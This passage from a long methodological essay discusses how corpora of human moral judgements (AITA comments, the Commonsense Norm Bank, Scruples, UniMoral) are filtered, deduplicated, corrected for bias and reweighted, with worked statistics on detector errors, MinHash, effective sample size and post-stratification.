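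Deleting everything a detector flags also removes some comments written by people. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran an older detector, designed for GPT-2, on 59,947 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9 per cent of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5 per cent of general posts. Some of the flagged posts may have been machine-written, so the true error rates may be lower, but even a low error rate is a problem when machine text is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 comments are machine-written, and a detector catches 80 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1.5 per cent of the human ones. It will flag 160 machine comments and 147 human ones, so nearly half of the deletions will be mistakes.

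Human judgement is hard to rely on instead. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers said they had seen machine-generated ones. Of those 44, 64 per cent mentioned an AI-like style as a clue, making it the most common, and 43 per cent mentioned overly fluent or generic text. Yet Xu and Malkin cite a study in which human raters were only slightly better than chance at identifying machine-generated text.

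Fluency also gets a generated reason through a quality filter. A chatbot asked about Dana might write that her excitement was understandable, but that her sister had relied on a clear commitment and had no time to find an alternative. This answer is relevant, covers both sides and names a principle. It would probably score high on justification, deliberation and fairness under the weighting scheme of Munir and colleagues. Such features used to be reasonable evidence of care, because a person had to think about the case to produce them. Now someone can get them by pasting the post into a chatbot, without having reached any verdict. If a researcher removes suspiciously fluent comments and then gives well-written ones more weight, the two filters work against each other.

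Votes don't filter out machine-written comments either. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of machine and human comments in 102 combinations of forum and month. The scores differed reliably in 26, and machine comments scored higher in 25 of these. Ten of the 26 came from a relationship advice forum, where people often ask for moral judgements.

A record of how someone typed an answer is better evidence, because it shows how the person produced the text. Xu and Malkin found that copying and pasting were relatively reliable signs of AI use, and they recommend recording keystrokes. When people on Prolific were asked not to use AI, no use was detected. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but lowered the quality of the data. Keystrokes cannot distinguish a participant who had a model invent an answer from one who had it tidy up their English. The second person's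 verdict is genuine, and a researcher might keep it while treating the wording of the reason with caution. None of these methods helps with archived Reddit comments, which have no keystroke records.

Invented stories need different treatment. If Dana made up the dog and the concert, commenters who believed her still gave sincere verdicts about the conflict she described. The case does not meet Rawls's requirement that the dispute be real, but the judgements may be as careful as any others. A researcher who suspects a story can mark the post as doubtful and keep the verdicts for uses that allow hypothetical cases.

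### Filters that favour a way of writing

People who reason equally well can write very differently, so a filter that responds to style will favour some of them. The best recent evidence comes from an audit of Reddit's AI search (formerly Reddit Answers), which writes a single answer from comments across the site. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) submitted 10,000 questions to it three times each, drawn from 20 advice and support forums, including ones on relationships, parenting and marriage. They then compared the comments it used with others in the same threads, so that a thread's topic or popularity could not explain any difference.

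Comments that were one standard deviation more formal had 49 per cent higher odds of selection. Comments with more signs of personal experience, such as "I" and the past tense, had 21 per cent lower odds. If a typical comment had a 10 per cent chance of selection, the greater formality would raise it to about 14 per cent, and the signs of personal experience would lower it to about 8 per cent. Warm and encouraging language also lowered the odds slightly, while words such as "should" and "must" raised them.

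Votes mattered even more. The median selected comment scored higher than 91 per cent of its thread, compared with 45 per cent for the median unselected comment. Selected comments were also earlier, with a median of 1.2 hours after the post instead of 5.9. Most unpopular views were therefore left out, as comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1 per cent of all comments but only 0.5 per cent of those selected.

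Reddit's voters also preferred formal comments to personal ones. The search feature's preferences shrank but did not disappear when Goyal and colleagues controlled for score, position and timing. Selecting highly voted comments and then having a language model grade them may therefore favour formal comments twice.

The study is observational and concerns a search tool rather than a filter for moral data. Search Engine Journal notes that it has not been peer reviewed. Formal comments may simply have answered the questions better, although the main results held up in checks for this. AITA might also differ from the forums in the sample.

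The pattern is worrying for moral data because personal comments can show that the commenter has been in a similar situation. "My brother did this to me and I lost the deposit" is evidence that the commenter knows what Dana's sister went through. The more formal "One should honour commitments on which others rely" is tidier and may be equally sound, but it gives no such evidence.

### Correcting judgements instead of removing them

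Removing a response makes sense when it expresses no judgement, as with a joke or a chatbot's reply posted unread. A person who was misinformed or biased still has values, and might have reached a different verdict without those problems. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose to predict that verdict. They took the idea partly from US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.

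The researchers' example is deciding which patient should receive a kidney. They first ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of patients should and should not influence the decision. They then remove vague and repeated items from the answers, add features that ethicists have proposed, and check the revised list with new participants. In preliminary surveys, nearly everyone accepted urgency and time on the waiting list, and the vast majority rejected race, gender, religion and wealth. People disagreed about criminal records and the number of dependents.

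Participants then choose between pairs of patients for whom the accepted features conflict. One patient might be younger, for instance, while the other has waited longer. Participants can also choose to flip a coin, which shows which differences they think too small to matter. Machine learning fits a model to each person's choices, much like the kidney models of Boerstler and colleagues. The new element is a set of corrections:

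- **Bias.** The researchers hide features that people agree should not count. Other details can still reveal them, as a postcode may indicate race, so the researchers also compare the chances of, say, black and white patients who are otherwise alike, and adjust the model for any gap. This means they have to collect the forbidden information in order to detect its influence.
- **Ignorance.** They give people different amounts of relevant information and measure how the choices change. Suppose 60 per cent of people who know little would choose patient A, but only 45 per cent of similar people who know the chances of a successful transplant would. About 15 points of A's support then depended on ignorance.
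- **Confusion.** They vary the number of features shown. If a participant gives great weight to a feature when each patient has nine, but not when each has three, the complexity may have confused them.

The result is a prediction of what a person would choose if informed, rational and impartial. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg imagine a surgeon who has to pick a transplant recipient at three in the morning. If her choice differs from what a corrected model of her judgements predicts, she has a reason to stop and think, though the decision remains hers. They suggest that models of many people could be combined in the same way, and call this "artificial improved democracy".

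Correcting judgements keeps in the data people whom a filter would exclude, and it suits faults that show up only in groups, such as leniency towards one's own gender. But Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that it can be hard to tell confusion from a reasonable response to context. A feature's weight can properly change as more facts appear. Having several children, for example, may count in a patient's favour until one learns that the patient abused them. They also admit that editing the list can let bias in, and that they had not tested all of their suggested corrections. Others fear that relying on such systems would erode people's moral skills and that people would struggle to notice a system's mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that these dangers are overblown and the benefits outweigh them, but it is too early to say until all the corrections have been tested.

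The method also depends on consensus about which features are irrelevant. It corrects for racial bias because participants agree that race should not count. In a society where most people sincerely thought it should, the same procedure would keep race in the model. This is the problem of the sincere bigot again, and it arises because the method relies on people's own standards. Whoever chooses which facts make people "informed" also has considerable influence in a controversial case.

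Finally, a corrected verdict is a prediction about a judgement that nobody has made. The information experiment shows that support for patient A would fall by about 15 points, but not which individuals would change their minds. Where possible, it would be better to give the same people the missing facts and ask them again. This is feasible in a new survey but nearly impossible for an old AITA thread, because the commenters have moved on and the other party to the dispute never gave their side. For archived data, researchers can at least leave the comments in place and mark suspected defects in a separate field, with the evidence for each, so that anyone who thinks a filter was too strict can undo it.

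## Duplicates and judgements that are not independent

Judgements that pass every filter may still repeat one another. If 1,000 records contain the judgement that breaking a promise is wrong, a researcher needs to know whether 1,000 people reached that view or the records are copies of one person's sentence.

### Five kinds of repetition

| Repetition | Example | Error or evidence? |
|---|---|---|
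| Copied text | Someone reposts Dana's story word for word, or pastes in another user's comment | An error if the corpus counts it twice |
| Reworded cases | Two posts describe cancelling on a relative in different words | Evidence if they describe separate events, an error if one retells the other |
| Records generated from templates | A program turns "cancelling on your sister" into "Should I cancel on my sister?" and copies the label | No new evidence about people, though it may help a model cope with different wording |
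| The same argument from different people | Ten commenters separately point out that the sister was relying on Dana | Evidence |
| Verdicts that follow earlier ones | A commenter sees twenty YTAs and adds another | Weak evidence |

When ten people separately think of the same reason, they show that it has wide reach, meaning that it occurs to many people and seems to them to matter. If they copied it from one popular comment, they presumably agreed with it, but their comments don't show wide reach and are about as informative as ten upvotes. Even separate agreement is evidence only of reach, since all of Dana's commenters rely on her account.

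The text of a repeated comment often doesn't show which kind of repetition it is. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) observe in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that two documents rarely express an idea in identical words unless one derives from the other or both quote a shared source. That is a safe assumption for a 57-word AITA comment, but not for "You promised", which dozens of people could write without seeing one another's comments. A program that deletes repeated text would remove such independent judgements along with the copies, so a corpus should keep the author, time and thread of each comment.

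### Word overlap and the bear

The usual way to find near-duplicates is to measure how much text two records share. Jaccard similarity is the number of items that two sets have in common, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Removing duplicates by word overlap can delete cases that differ in a morally important way. Delphi classifies "killing a bear to save your child" as acceptable and "killing a bear to please your child" as wrong. The phrases share six of the eight distinct words they contain between them, so their similarity is 0.75. A program that treats anything above 0.7 as a duplicate would delete one of them, and with it the evidence that the purpose of the killing matters. It would also delete either "driving your friend to the airport with your car", which Delphi labels nice, or "driving your friend to the airport with a car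 you stole", which it labels bad, because they share eight of eleven distinct words, a similarity of 0.73.

Most large projects compare short runs of characters or words, which makes the score sensitive to word order. The choice of unit changes the result considerably:

| Unit | Shared by the bear phrases | In at least one phrase | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Runs of five characters | 22 | 38 | 0.58 |
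| Runs of seven characters | 18 | 38 | 0.47 |
| Runs of five words | 0 | 6 | 0 |

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a paper on preparing multilingual training data, uses runs of five characters and a threshold of 0.8. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses runs of seven characters and a threshold of 0.95 between training samples. Either method would keep both bear phrases.

Long cases are more likely to be wrongly removed as duplicates. In a post of 2,000 characters, replacing "save" with "please" would change only about 20 of roughly 2,000 runs of seven characters. The two versions would score about 0.99, so even the strictest of these thresholds would remove one of them. Full AITA posts are often this long, and a single word can change how people judge them. For example, many people would probably judge Dana differently if her sister "had" found a kennel rather than "hadn't".

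These methods come from cleaning web pages, where small differences usually don't matter. Lee and colleagues found many near-duplicates that were identical except for names, products or dates, such as flight advertisements that differed mainly in places and dates. A model loses little if it is trained on only one of those advertisements.

### Searching millions of records

Comparing every pair directly is impractical for a large corpus, since 1.7 million records form about 1.4 trillion pairs. MinHash avoids this by replacing each record with a short signature. A hash function assigns an effectively random number to every word or run of characters, and the program keeps the smallest number in each record. The smallest number across two records is equally likely to belong to any of their items. The records have the same minimum only if they share that item, so the chance of a match equals their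 Jaccard similarity, which is 0.75 for the bear phrases when compared by single words. The share of matches across many hash functions estimates this similarity.

The program then groups the numbers into bands and compares two records only if they match on every number in at least one band. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* uses 14 bands of eight numbers, so the chance that a pair with similarity s becomes a candidate is

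1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

The chance that a pair of records becomes a candidate is about 5 per cent when their similarity s is 0.5, 77 per cent when s is 0.75 and over 99.9 per cent when s is 0.9. The program checks the candidates against its threshold, joins matching records into clusters and keeps one record from each. If A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in one cluster, even if A and C are not similar enough to match directly. Clustering can therefore remove a record that does not match the one kept.

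Developers choose deduplication settings partly to suit their computing capacity. *MegaMath* (2025), a corpus of mathematical text, chose a similarity threshold of 0.75 over 0.70 and 0.80, based on training experiments and the computing capacity available. That threshold may be right for web pages about mathematics, but it doesn't show how similar two moral cases must be to count as the same case.

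Word overlap also misses repetition in substance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that paraphrases, translations and short questions inside much longer documents can have low Jaccard similarity. "Shooting a grizzly that was attacking my son" describes much the same act as killing a bear to save your child, but the two phrases share only the word "a".

Embeddings can help with paraphrases. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces for a text, with texts of similar meaning usually receiving similar lists. Researchers often compare two lists a and b by cosine similarity,

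cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In a toy example with two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more. This method could match the grizzly to the bear, but it might also match the two bear phrases, because both are about killing a bear for a child. Similarity of topic is not similarity of moral facts, so embeddings may make the original danger worse.

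### Comparing verdicts and reasons before deletion

A natural remedy is to use text similarity only to find possible duplicates, and then to compare their verdicts and reasons. The program would merge two similar records only if the verdict and the reason both matched. It would keep both bear phrases because their verdicts differ. It would also keep two similar comments that both blame Dana, one for breaking a promise and the other for putting friends before family.

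The rule works less well when the same story receives different verdicts. Suppose someone posts Dana's story twice in identical words, and the flair is YTA the first time and NTA the second. The rule would keep both copies because the verdicts differ, and a model would train on the same story with contradictory labels. The researcher should merge the copies but keep every individual verdict, since the disagreement is real. The program therefore needs to check whether the facts differ before it compares the verdicts.

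Merging records that share a judgement and a reason can also discard evidence about what does not matter. Suppose people accept killing a bear to save their own child and killing one to save a stranger, and give the same reason for both. The rule would merge the two records, but together they show that the judgement doesn't depend on family ties. A model trained only on the case about the child might wrongly learn that it does.

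Merging similar cases only when their verdicts and reasons match makes similar cases with opposite verdicts look more common than they are. Suppose a corpus has 100 pairs of similar cases, of which 90 have matching verdicts and reasons and ten have opposite verdicts. Merging each of the 90 pairs into one record leaves 110 records, and the share that belong to opposite pairs rises from 10 to 18 per cent. The higher share may be useful in training, because such pairs show which details matter, but it would mislead anyone estimating how often a small change reverses a verdict.

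The rule is still better than deletion by text alone, as long as it merges only records with the same facts and keeps a count of what it merged. Most records in the Norm Bank have verdicts without reasons, so the program could compare only their facts and verdicts. To test the rule, researchers could remove duplicates from one corpus both ways, train one model on each version with equal numbers of records, and test both models on new pairs of cases that differ in one detail. In some pairs, that detail should be one that people think is irrelevant, because otherwise a model could do well by changing its verdict every time.

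### How the Norm Bank reached 1.7 million records

The Norm Bank contains much deliberate repetition. Jiang and colleagues drew about 1.5 million records from Social Chemistry 101, 144,000 from Moral Stories, 28,000 from Social Bias Frames (a dataset about offensive implications in online posts) and 21,000 from ETHICS. Social Chemistry 101 has only 292,000 rules of thumb, so they made about five records from each rule on average.

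The increase comes from templates. An action can appear alone, with its situation, or with its situation and the person's intention, and each version can be a statement or a question, which makes six forms. Moral Stories has about 12,000 stories with two actions each, so six forms per action gives 12,000 × 2 × 6 = 144,000 records, which matches its total. In another 478,000 records, the model has to agree or disagree with a moral statement. These include the reversed statements described earlier. The team also varied punctuation, capital letters and grammar so that Delphi could handle untidy questions.

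This is a reasonable way to teach a model that wording shouldn't change a verdict, but if an annotator mislabelled an action, every form of that action carries the wrong label.

Delphi's results seem to show how redundant the records are. It reached 86.9 per cent accuracy after training on 0.1 per cent of the examples (at most 1,700 records) and 93.2 per cent after training on all of them. A thousand times more data therefore cut the error rate roughly in half, from 13.1 to 6.8 per cent.

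Redundancy is only one possible explanation. Delphi started from a language model that had already learned a lot from other text, so a few examples may have been enough to teach it the format of the task. Many of the test items may also have been easy. A random 0.1 per cent sample would also rarely include two forms of the same rule, so nearly all its records were separate judgements. If each judgement has about five forms, the full data had 1,000 times as many records as the sample but only about 200 times as many separate judgements.

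The remaining 99.9 per cent may still have been useful, because the last few points of accuracy may come from the unusual cases that matter most. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi either on simple actions alone, such as "speaking", or on a mixture that included actions with context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The mixture gave 89.7 per cent accuracy and the simple actions 87.1 per cent, although the mixture was a seventh of the size. This suggests that variety of context matters more than the number of records, which is another reason to be careful about deleting cases that differ by a few words.

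A more direct test of redundancy would compare two training sets of equal size, one with every form of a fifth of the original judgements and the other with one form of every original judgement. If the second set gave much better results, the extra forms were adding less than new judgements would.

### What clustered judgements are worth

Judgements can overlap in information even when nobody copied anything. Verdicts from one AITA thread tend to resemble one another because they concern the same conduct. Survey statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent judgements that would carry as much information. For n judgements in equal groups of m, it is

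n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here ρ measures how alike judgements in the same group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than judgements from different groups, and 1 if everyone in each group agrees. For example, if half of the threads have 72 per cent of commenters blaming the poster and the other half have 28 per cent, ρ is about 0.2.

With 1,000 comments in threads of 50 and ρ = 0.2, the effective sample size is 1,000/(1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 93. Collecting more comments from the same 20 threads would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 20/0.2, or 100. Spreading the 1,000 comments over 200 threads of five would raise it to about 556. If five template records all copy one label, ρ is 1 and they count as a single judgement.

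Lourie and colleagues collected an average of 19 verdicts for each anecdote in Scruples. If ρ were 0.2 there too, the 626,714 verdicts would be equivalent to about 135,000 independent ones, or somewhat fewer because some anecdotes received many more verdicts than others.

These figures apply to questions about the forum as a whole, such as how often its users blame posters. If a researcher only wants to know what people think of Dana, it does no harm that all 40 commenters in her thread judged the same case, but it still matters whether they influenced one another. If that influence alone produced a correlation of 0.1, the 40 verdicts would carry about as much information as eight independent ones, since 40/(1 + 39 × 0.1) ≈ 8.

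### Verdicts that follow earlier verdicts

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, measured how earlier votes influence later ones. On a social news website where users voted comments up or down, they randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments an artificial first vote. An artificial upvote made the next viewer 32 per cent more likely to vote the comment up, and raised final ratings by 25 per cent on average. Users tended to correct artificial downvotes, so those had no comparable lasting effect. Because the first votes were assigned at random, differences in comment quality cannot explain the result.

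On AITA, this would mean that a comment can become the official verdict partly because it got an early upvote. But the experiment concerned votes on comments, so it provides little evidence about whether people change their own moral verdicts when they see what others think.

Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, investigated that question using AITA cases. They selected 135 dilemmas with a total of 54,827 verdicts, deliberately including many dilemmas that had divided the forum. Each of 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas and rated their confidence. They then saw how many AITA users agreed with them, how certain the users on each side seemed, both, or neither, and judged each dilemma again without seeing any arguments.

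The researchers counted a judgement as weakened if the participant changed the verdict or became less confident, and as strengthened if the participant kept the verdict and became more confident. They measured strengthening only among participants whose confidence could still increase.

| Information shown | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Share agreeing and disagreeing | 15.9% | 25.9% |
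| Certainty on each side | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

When participants saw only how opinion was divided, 27.3 per cent of judgements weakened among those in the minority, compared with 7.9 per cent among those in the majority. At these rates, if 100 people split 60 to 40, about 11 in the minority would weaken their judgement, compared with about five in the majority. Many of them would only lose confidence, but others could change sides, so an early majority could grow without anybody offering a new argument.

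The experiment may understate the effect on real threads because participants committed to a verdict before they saw any numbers, whereas an AITA reader can see popular comments before forming an opinion. It could also overstate the effect, because the numbers were more prominent than they would be on Reddit and the researchers measured only immediate changes. Chen and colleagues also point out that a changed judgement is not necessarily better or worse. Learning that most people disagree can be a good reason to reconsider.

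In a corpus, a judgement made after reading other people's is less independent, whether or not it is better. Chen and colleagues measured opinion on each dilemma by counting comments instead of votes, partly because votes tend to concentrate on the majority or official verdict. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to each post, partly to make the verdicts more independent. This excludes replies to other commenters, but not direct replies from people who read the other comments first. Researchers could also compare early and late comments, although late commenters may know more because the poster has answered questions. New surveys can avoid the problem by recording each person's verdict and reason before showing them anyone else's.

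### Leakage between training and test sets

Duplicates do the most damage when one copy is in the training data and another is in the test set. The test is meant to measure how a model judges new cases, but a model can answer a repeated case from memory. Lee and colleagues found that 4.6 per cent of the validation examples in C4, a large collection of web pages, had a near-duplicate in the training data, as did 14.4 per cent of those in a collection of news articles.

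Near-duplicates can also distort perplexity, a score for how badly a language model predicts text. One existing model scored 10.1 on test sentences with near-duplicates in its training data and 23.6 on those without. It scored 21.8 on the published test set, which mixed the two, so it looked better than it was on new text.

Duplicates can also inflate accuracy. Suppose a model judges 80 per cent of new moral cases correctly and 99 per cent of those repeated from the training data. If 14 per cent of the test items are repeats, its score will be about 82.7 per cent. Leakage can also change the ranking of models, because those that memorise more gain more from it.

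Some leaks between training and test data are specific to moral corpora. A random split could put different forms of one Norm Bank judgement on both sides, so a model might train on "helping a friend" and be tested on "Should I help a friend?" It is safer to assign each original judgement to one side before generating variants. An AITA thread may also appear in two corpora, with its title in Social Chemistry 101 and its full text in Scruples. A developer who trains on one and tests on the other should first check for shared threads.

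Posts can also contain the verdict, because people edit them after reading the comments. If Dana added "Edit: OK, I was wrong, I've apologised", a model could predict the verdict without judging her conduct. Lourie and colleagues therefore recovered the original text from a copy that a bot posts in each thread, and discarded posts for which they could not find a copy. They also aligned the splits of the two parts of Scruples, so that developers could use the paired actions to help predict verdicts on the full anecdotes without training on actions taken from test posts.

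When a duplicate appears in both the training and test sets, Lee and colleagues remove the training copy. Unlike duplicates, similar cases with opposite verdicts don't inflate the test score. If a model has memorised that killing a bear to save your child is acceptable, that memory will count against it when it has to judge killing a bear to please your child. Such pairs also help to show whether the model has learned which facts matter.

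## Cultural skew and attempts to correct it

Even a corpus without duplicates or defective judgements can record mostly one society's morality. This cultural skew can come from the people who judge, the cases they judge, the language they judge in, or the moral concepts researchers use to code their reasons.

Correcting one of these does not correct the others. Suppose a team decides that too many Americans have judged Dana, and recruits 500 people in India to judge her as well. The judges are more varied, but they are still judging a quarrel about kennels and concert tickets from an English-language forum. If the team recruits only people who read English, it misses most of India's population. And if its form lists "autonomy" and "fairness" as possible reasons but not a younger sister's duties to an older one, anyone who had those duties in mind has to choose another reason.

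### The people and cases behind the Norm Bank

Jiang and colleagues tabulated the demographic details that earlier papers had reported about the people who supplied the Commonsense Norm Bank's moral judgements. They describe these people as mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States.

According to Forbes and colleagues, 137 workers helped build Social Chemistry 101, the Norm Bank's largest source. Of these, 89 per cent identified as white and 7 per cent as Black, 80 per cent had a bachelor's degree or some college education, and 94 per cent had spent at least ten years in the US. The dataset's 292,000 rules of thumb average about 2,100 per worker, so one person's habits of judgement could affect thousands of records.

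Forbes and colleagues also had 50 workers label each of 400 rules to see whether the workers' backgrounds affected their judgements. Women, younger people and the more highly educated tended to judge actions more favourably. These effects were weak, but the workers were too alike for the test to show much about how people elsewhere would judge.

The cases being judged are just as concentrated. Talat and colleagues pointed out in their first response to Delphi, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), that all of Delphi's datasets came partly or wholly from Reddit, and that AITA supplied all or much of three of them. Adding judges from other countries would therefore still mean asking them about Reddit users' problems.

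Combining the labels narrows the range of views further. Fraser and colleagues note that Americans disagree sharply about many moral issues, but that a majority vote removes the minority's answer before training. They add that the lost views may belong disproportionately to already marginalised groups.

Delphi's answers show some of the effects. It classifies greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, so it has picked up some foreign customs, perhaps from the web text its underlying language model was first trained on. But it calls eating with the left hand normal in India and Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean and offensive. In the human rights test, it wrongly denied rights in about 3 per cent of questions about people from particular continents or regions, such as Africa and the Middle East, but in none of the questions about gender or sexual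 orientation.

Jiang and colleagues took the customs about kissing and eating from etiquette guides. Such examples can show that a model fails to account for a custom, but they don't measure how well it predicts what people in India would say. Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of agreement in *NLPositionality*. They asked volunteers on a website for online experiments to relabel 600 items, some from Social Chemistry 101 and the rest from a hate-speech dataset. They collected 16,299 labels from 1,096 people in 87 countries and calculated how closely each group's labels correlated with those of the datasets and of several models, including Delphi.

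The datasets and models agreed best with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Non-native English speakers were among the people they agreed with least. The models are now outdated, but the finding about the Social Chemistry labels remains relevant because those labels are still in use. The study had fewer than 13 volunteers per country on average, too few to describe most countries separately. Everyone also labelled the same English items, so the study varied only the judges.

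### Forty million decisions from volunteers

The Moral Machine, a website about driverless cars, collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. With so many answers, chance errors in the overall results are tiny. But visitors chose to take part, and the researchers describe them in Behavioral Scientist as internet-connected, tech-savvy people who were curious about driverless cars. Adding more visitors of the same kind would not make the sample more representative.

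Most countries shared the main preferences, such as sparing more people over fewer, but differed in how strongly they held them. Countries with similar answers were grouped into three clusters. The Western cluster contains most English-speaking, Catholic, Orthodox and Protestant countries. The Eastern cluster contains most Islamic, Confucian and South Asian countries, and the Southern cluster contains Latin American countries and former French colonies. In countries with a strong rule of law, people were more willing to sacrifice jaywalkers to spare pedestrians who had obeyed the traffic signal.

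Self-selection makes these differences harder to interpret. The site's visitors may be fairly ordinary people in a country where nearly everyone is online, but an urban elite in a country with little internet access. Some of the gap between two countries could therefore reflect who visited the site. The researchers suggest that a government in the Eastern cluster might reconsider European guidelines on driverless cars before adopting them, but they say it would first need to survey a representative sample of its citizens.

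The cases were also the same everywhere. The researchers chose nine attributes to vary, including age, fitness and social status, so participants could not show that something else mattered more to them.

### Six languages and one set of stories

Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, also tried to correct the skew in language. Their dataset, UniMoral, contains judgements made in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Participants chose between two actions in a dilemma. In the longer version of the study, they also explained their choice and its consequence, and rated how far the choice reflected each of four ethical approaches: following rules, doing good for the majority, respecting rights and acting with good character. They also completed two questionnaires about their moral and cultural values.

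The dilemmas came from a narrower range of sources. Kumar and Jurgens took 16 from established psychological tests, including one in which a school board chooses between a programme for gifted pupils and one for special education, and asked a language model to write nine English variants of each. Another 200 came from Reddit forums, including AITA, and a model rewrote these too. Translation software then produced the other five language versions, which the team checked by hand.

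Translation does not remove the skew in the stories. In one example, a police officer called Kevin has to decide whether to arrest his cousin, and he is still called Kevin in Chinese and Russian. English has a single word for cousin, but Chinese has different words for a son of one's father's brother and for other male cousins. The Chinese scenario uses the first, while one of the possible actions uses the second. This may confuse readers about how the two men are related, in a dilemma that depends on family loyalty.

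| Where skew can enter | Commonsense Norm Bank | UniMoral |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Mainly educated, white US crowdworkers | Online participants in six languages |
| Cases | Largely from Reddit | Psychological tests and Reddit |
| Language | English | Six languages, with five translated from English |
| Concepts for coding reasons | Few reasons to code | Four ethical approaches, a fixed list of factors and two questionnaires |

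People in all six language groups rated good character highly. Arabic and Hindi speakers also gave high ratings to rights, Spanish speakers to the good of the majority, and Russian speakers to following rules. Sacred values had more influence among Arabic and Hindi speakers, and politeness among Chinese speakers. Kumar and Jurgens suggest that these differences may come from cultural variation in moral philosophy.

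That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is thin. Each language in UniMoral has 582 of the longer responses, and each participant judged seven dilemmas, so about 83 people represent Arabic speakers worldwide. Groups may also differ in how readily they use the top of a rating scale, which would look like a difference in values. UniMoral's overall size is unclear too, since the paper gives a total of 5,256 in one place and 8,784 in another. The figures for each language add up to the larger number.

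The four approaches come from Western moral philosophy and psychology, which limits what the ratings can show. A participant who thinks Kevin owes his cousin protection because of what their families have done for each other could rate this as a matter of rules, rights or character. Whichever they choose, the rating doesn't record the idea of a debt between families, so someone would have to read the written explanation to find it. The list of 60 values that Russo and colleagues drew from AITA comments is similarly limited, because it contains only what people on that forum mentioned.

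### Changing a model's language

A developer might hope to avoid collecting new judgements by asking a model the same question in another language. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models on moral questions in UniMoral's six languages. They used two English datasets, a Chinese one and UniMoral, and translated the first three into the other languages.

They scored the models with weighted F1, a measure similar to accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. On UniMoral, where each language has its own human labels, the scores were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On the Chinese dataset, asking in Chinese did not bring the models closer to Chinese judgements. The best score there was 0.51, in Russian, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind.

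Farid and colleagues argue that translation cannot explain the English advantage on UniMoral, because they regard both its scenarios and its judgements as native to each language. But according to Kumar and Jurgens, who made the dataset, only the judgements are native. The scenarios are English texts and machine translations of them, so poor translation remains a possible cause.

The very low Hindi score may reflect models mostly repeating one answer, whatever the dilemma, rather than their moral judgement. UniMoral's choices split almost evenly between the two actions, so a model that always picked the same action would be right about half the time. Its F1 would be about 0.67 for that action and 0 for the other, which averages about 0.33, close to the observed 0.32. Checking how often the models chose each action would help to settle this.

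The models' explanations varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues had one model explain its answers and another sort the explanations into ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on overall welfare, was the most common framework in every language except Hindi, where duty came first. The team takes this as a sign that models apply shared, Western-oriented ideas in every language. An expert checked 20 explanations in English and 20 in Hindi and mostly agreed with the sorting, but the team reported no similar check for the other four languages. The ten frameworks came from existing taxonomies, so the sorting model would have to put a local idea under one of them even if it fit none.

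Farid and colleagues also traced phrases from one model's answers back to its training data. About 89 per cent of the web pages that matched its Chinese answers were in Chinese. The tool looks for identical wording, so Chinese answers will mostly match Chinese pages whether or not the model drew on Chinese moral thought. The researchers accept that such matches do not show what caused a judgement.

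These results suggest that prompting in another language is a poor substitute for asking the people who speak it. Farid and colleagues also warn against equating a language with a culture, since people who speak the same language may not share a moral outlook.

### How post-stratification works

When a corpus contains some judges from an under-represented group, a researcher can give their judgements more weight. Post-stratification does this by making each group count in proportion to its share of a chosen population.

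Suppose 1,000 people judge whether Dana acted wrongly. Of these, 900 belong to group A, and 80 per cent of them say she did. The other 100 belong to group B, and only 30 per cent of them agree. The raw result is

(900 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.3) / 1,000 = 75 per cent.

If the researcher wants the two groups to count equally, each judge's weight w is their group's target share divided by its share of the sample. That is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for someone in A, and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for someone in B. The 720 people in A who blame Dana count as 400, and the 30 in B count as 150. The weighted share who blame Dana is therefore 550 out of 1,000, or 55 per cent.

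The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on a few people. If judgements are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of their weighted average is σ²Σw²/(Σw)². An ordinary average of n judgements has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

Here the weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 900 × (5/9)² + 100 × 5², or about 2,778. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000²/2,778, which is 360. Weighting reduces the effective sample by 640 judgements, and any clustering of judgements in threads would reduce it further.

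The formula also shows which group to recruit from next. Another 900 people from group A would raise the effective sample size only from 360 to 379, while another 100 from group B would raise it to 655. With only 100 people from B and equal shares, it could never exceed 400, however many people from A took part.

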